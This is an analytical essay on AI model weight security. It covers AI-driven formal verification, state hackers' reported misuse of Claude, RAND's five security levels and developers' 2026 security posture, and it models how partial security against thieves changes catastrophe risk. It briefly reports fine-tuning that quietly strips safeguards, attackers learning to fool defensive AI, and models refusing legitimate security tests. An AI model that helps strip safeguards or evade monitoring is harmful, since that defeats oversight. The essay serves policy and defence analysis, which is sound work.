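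Programmers already run "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned 239 of these tests into exact statements covering every input under 64 megabytes, then wrote proofs of the statements. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. If a proof failed because of a bug in the code, Claude could fix the code first. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs and wrote about 180 million lines of proofs.

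Within the limits of such a proof, no number of attackers can find an input that crashes the program, because none exists. Saturation is complete within those limits, but they are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the tested entry points, in a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a first complete proof for an x86 program, which two security teams produced with frontier models and expert guidance.

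A program can also be insecure without ever crashing, so a proof that it never crashes doesn't show that it's secure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such flaws, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. One flaw on Anthropic's list let an outsider gain administrator rights in the messaging program Rocket.Chat.

Attackers have benefited from AI too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The model did most of the work. The hackers didn't have Claude's weights, so Anthropic could watch what they did and close their accounts. Nobody can work out from cases like these whether attackers or defenders have gained more, because attackers don't publish their results.

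### Access without the weights

People who argue that openness helps defence often conflate using a model with holding its weights. Mozilla, the maintainers who received reports and the users who installed their fixes all benefited from Claude without holding its weights. Anthropic is also publishing some of the proofs, for code that needed no changes, and outsiders can check those without Claude. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so it can't show how much defenders gain from open ones.

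Having the weights does allow some things that access through a developer does not:

- **Private use.** An organisation can run the model on a network with no outside connection. This suits military systems, medical records and lists of unfixed flaws that nobody wants to send to a supplier.
- **Independent research.** Researchers can study the model's internal workings, or test what happens when someone removes its safeguards, without asking the developer.
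- **Independence from a supplier.** Customers can lose a closed model suddenly. In 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and Anthropic restricted access for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were American.
- **Adaptation.** A holder can retrain the model for its own systems and stop it from refusing legitimate security tests.

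Even holders who mean well can weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that small, apparently harmless retraining can do this, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Little of the defence described so far depends on these advantages. Defenders can find flaws, write fixes and prove code correct through a developer's service, and they could do much of the design work for a vaccine the same way. Work on secret networks is the clearest exception, though an open-weight model some months behind the best may be good enough for much of the routine work there. Safety research is another exception, but Seger and colleagues propose giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get, which would meet part of the need without publishing the weights.

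The benefit to defence therefore grows mainly with the number of people who can use a strong model, while leaks and unrecorded misuse grow with the number of copies of the weights. But relying on access instead of sharing the weights lets developers and governments choose who counts as a defender, and they may never include a small security team in a poor country.

### A head start for defenders

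Under the head-start proposal, a developer gives a new model to chosen defenders before everyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, argued for a version of this called "differential access" in 2025, and Glasswing put the idea into practice. Without a deliberate head start, attackers may obtain an equivalent model before defenders do. In Commey's baseline, capable attackers have one about four and a half months before ordinary defenders.

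*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that pushing the balance further towards defence is worthwhile whichever side is ahead now. Asking which side the balance favours is not very useful, because the term can mean the cost of attacking, the damage done or the stability of relations between states.

The objections from trailing organisations are especially strong here, because the first defenders to get access will probably be those that need it least. A hospital gains only when a supplier's fix reaches its own machines. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) raises a different problem. In its model, defensive AI can start out more effective than offensive AI, but each addition to the defence raises the return on the attacker's next investment, so the early lead can shrink. This effect is the opposite of saturation and is most plausible where attackers can learn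 to fool the defenders' AI.

A head start for defenders also creates a list of unreported flaws that attackers could steal. Anthropic's list contained almost 33,000 possible flaws that it had not reported to maintainers by November. Many may be false alarms or duplicates, but a thief with the list would know where to look without needing the model's weights.

Defenders' head start ends as soon as one holder releases an equally strong model to everyone, so it tends to be shorter when there are more holders. Suppose each holder independently releases such a model after five years on average, with the same chance at any moment. The average head start is then five years with one holder and six months with ten. Six months is about the current delay before open-weight models catch up in hacking. At the recent rate of about three fixes a day, maintainers would repair roughly 600 of the flaws on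 Anthropic's list in that time. Six months would be too short to develop a vaccine against a new disease and give it to the world's population.

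## Which holders partial security keeps out

Partial security stops weaker thieves but not the most capable states, so somebody may still steal the weights. A theft can end the defenders' head start just as a public release can. How much partial security lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous the thieves it stops are compared with those it doesn't.

### RAND's five security levels

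The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry, then set out five levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in the table.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
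|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
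| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at levels 1 to 4 will "likely" stop an operation of that size, but attackers may try more than once, and each attempt raises the chance that one succeeds.

The requirements rise steeply with each level. At level 2 a developer keeps weights on servers and off its staff's own devices. Level 3 requires two independent layers of defence, level 4 four, and level 5 eight. Level 5 also requires storing the weights, except the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The first version of a detailed standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

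RAND's specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about states. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage grants that stopping states is very hard. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and the Stuxnet cyberattack reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He still thinks weights are a good target to protect.

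The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year but only a handful at level 5. A developer whose weights are secured to level 3 is therefore exposed to many states, while one secured to level 4 is mainly at risk from a state that makes stealing them a top priority.

### Where developers stand in 2026

According to METR, developers promise in their safety policies to protect against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. OpenAI, for example, requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of any model that reaches its High threshold. Outsiders can't tell from such promises which thieves a company can stop today.

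Anthropic's current protections cover cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's latest risk assessment on the security blog rud.is. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop those attackers. It can't inspect its rivals' security, but it has little commercial reason to understate its own. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, even senior researchers, so Anthropic's stated protection seems to fall slightly short of that level.

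The controls include limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of its ten listed controls, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to substantially harden its systems by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, though without matching physical controls, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry reach RAND's security level 4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

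Outside estimates are rougher. A 2024 forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at RAND's level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would fail level 2. In 2025, Barnett and Scher expected companies on their current path to build highly advanced AI before they could keep states out.

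The leading developers seem to be somewhere around level 3, with gaps. Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder. Developers are adding data centres run by providers with uneven security, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make theft more attractive by closing easier routes. Some actors that cannot steal weights today may therefore be able to in a few years.

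### The same security under three assumptions

Suppose two careful developers hold the weights, and a strong state and six weaker actors, such as criminal groups and small companies, want them. Without effective security, all seven outsiders steal the weights on the first day and can run them. Partial security stops the six weaker actors but not the state.

This scenario uses invented hazards of 0.1 per cent a year for an ordinary holder and 5 per cent a year for an outlier, and the holders act independently. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years.

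| Assumption | No security | Partial security | Security that stops everyone | Share of risk that partial security removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine have the same hazard | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 66% |
| One weaker actor is the outlier | 45% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 93% |
| The strong state is the outlier | 45% | 41% | 2.0% | 8% |

If all nine holders pose equal hazards, partial security removes two thirds of the risk because it excludes six of them. If one of those six is the outlier, partial security removes nearly all of the risk. If the state is the outlier, only security that stops states makes much difference.

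A developer won't know which row applies to it. If exactly one of the seven outsiders is an outlier, and all seven are equally likely to be it, partial security removes 81 per cent of the risk on average. If the state is as likely to be the outlier as the other six combined, partial security removes about half.

Partial security can remove most of the risk even if it sometimes fails against the weaker actors. If each of the six still has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights on the first day, and one of them is the outlier, the ten-year risk is about 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when security stops all six and 45 per cent when it stops none.

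### Whether the best thieves are also the most reckless

Partial security stops the less skilled thieves, so if skilled thieves tend to be more cautious, the ones who get through are the safest. One reason to expect this caution is that rivals can deter a state capable of a billion-dollar operation more easily than they can deter a sect or criminal gang. Even if skill and caution were unrelated, the most reckless thief would probably be a weak one, because weak actors are far more numerous.

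Some actors able to get past partial security may still be dangerous. A state that makes weights one of its top few espionage priorities probably thinks the technology will decide a conflict, and may accept large risks to win it. States can also hide large programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Some skilled thieves also have little to lose. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget. Its hackers may be better than those of many richer countries, but its economy gives other governments less to threaten.

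Computing power makes strong thieves more dangerous relative to weak ones. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, notes that even Russia lacks the chips to sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI can. If four of the six weaker actors could not run the model at a dangerous scale, there would be five effective holders instead of nine. If each of those holders posed the same risk, partial security would then remove about two fifths of the total instead of two thirds. A lack of hardware gives less protection against uses that need less computing power, such as a single cyberattack or advice about a pathogen.

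Weaker actors may also get the weights later from a stronger thief. If one of the six is the outlier and the state's copy leaks to it after five years, the ten-year risk is 25 per cent instead of 3. A developer can't prevent this leak by tightening its own security after the state has the weights.

Published models may make the protection even shorter. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that open-weight models will stay about six months behind. If an equally dangerous model became public after six months, all six weaker actors would have it for the remaining nine and a half years. If one of them were an outlier, the ten-year risk would be 43 per cent, barely below the 45 per cent without security. Partial security against weaker actors is therefore most useful for abilities that public models will not soon have.

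Some outsiders may not need to steal the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study the theft of techniques for building better models, which are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give them away in a conversation. They report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. On that trend, a company that learned two years' worth of unpublished techniques could train an equivalent model with an eighth of the computing power. Stolen techniques help a firm with its own chips and engineers much more than they help a criminal gang.

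The outlier is more likely to be a weak actor for harms that need few steps and little hardware, and a state or large company for harms that need a data centre and a large organisation, such as automated AI research that gets out of control. Partial security therefore protects better against misuse by small groups than against reckless development by a rival power.

### When the thieves resemble the developers

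Some people who work on AI safety think weight security matters little for catastrophic risk. They expect every actor likely to run highly capable AI, including today's leading developers, to scale it up as fast as possible. On this view, another holder would probably behave much like the existing ones, so it would increase the risk, but not drastically.

Similarity alone does not support that conclusion. In the scenario's first row, the thieves are as careful as the developers, but without security they still raise the ten-year risk from 2.0 to 8.6 per cent. The argument is stronger if the developers are very dangerous. If all nine holders had a hazard of 5 per cent a year, the ten-year risk would be 64 per cent with the two developers alone, 79 per cent with partial security and 99 per cent with none, so partial security would remove only a fifth of the risk.

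Shared flaws also support the argument, since the developer may trigger a hidden flaw before any thief does. But a theft ends the developer's control over access. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

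Developers do not always treat other holders as equivalent to themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, when Anthropic substantially rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible actors could take the lead. If that is right, theft by such actors matters more than it would if all holders were equally hazardous.

Security could also do harm. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that protecting weights may intensify a race, since the expectation of theft can calm one. Jordan has also questioned the consensus that stronger security at leading developers is good. This objection mostly applies to security that keeps out states, because a strong state that can still steal the weights has about the same reason to race as before. Partial security would mainly affect races between companies,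 since it blocks the industrial spies a commercial rival might hire.

### Fewer holders and an agreed pause

Keeping weights from an actor can be useful even if that actor would never cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher argue that every additional actor able to do frontier development makes a coordinated pause harder. A stolen model that isn't dangerous in itself can still add such an actor if it helps its holder do AI research.

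Suppose each holder independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining a pause and keeping to it. The probability that all nine holders in the scenario would do so is 39 per cent. With partial security, only the two developers and the state would have to agree, and the probability would rise to 73 per cent.

A pause might work even if some holders did not join. Governments could try to cut off a small holder's chips. Barnett and Scher consider chips convenient to control because few companies make them and large numbers of them are easy to detect, but they warn that better algorithms may reduce the number needed for dangerous work. They do not say how many holders would make a worldwide halt impossible. One test they suggest for a new model is whether the world could still stop AI development if the model's weights were public.

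Partial security does less to protect one country's ability to pause first. Barnett and Scher write that if American companies had a large lead, the United States might be able to pause alone for a short time and use the lead to negotiate. A strong state that stole the leading model would close much of that gap, so the two countries would probably have to stop together.
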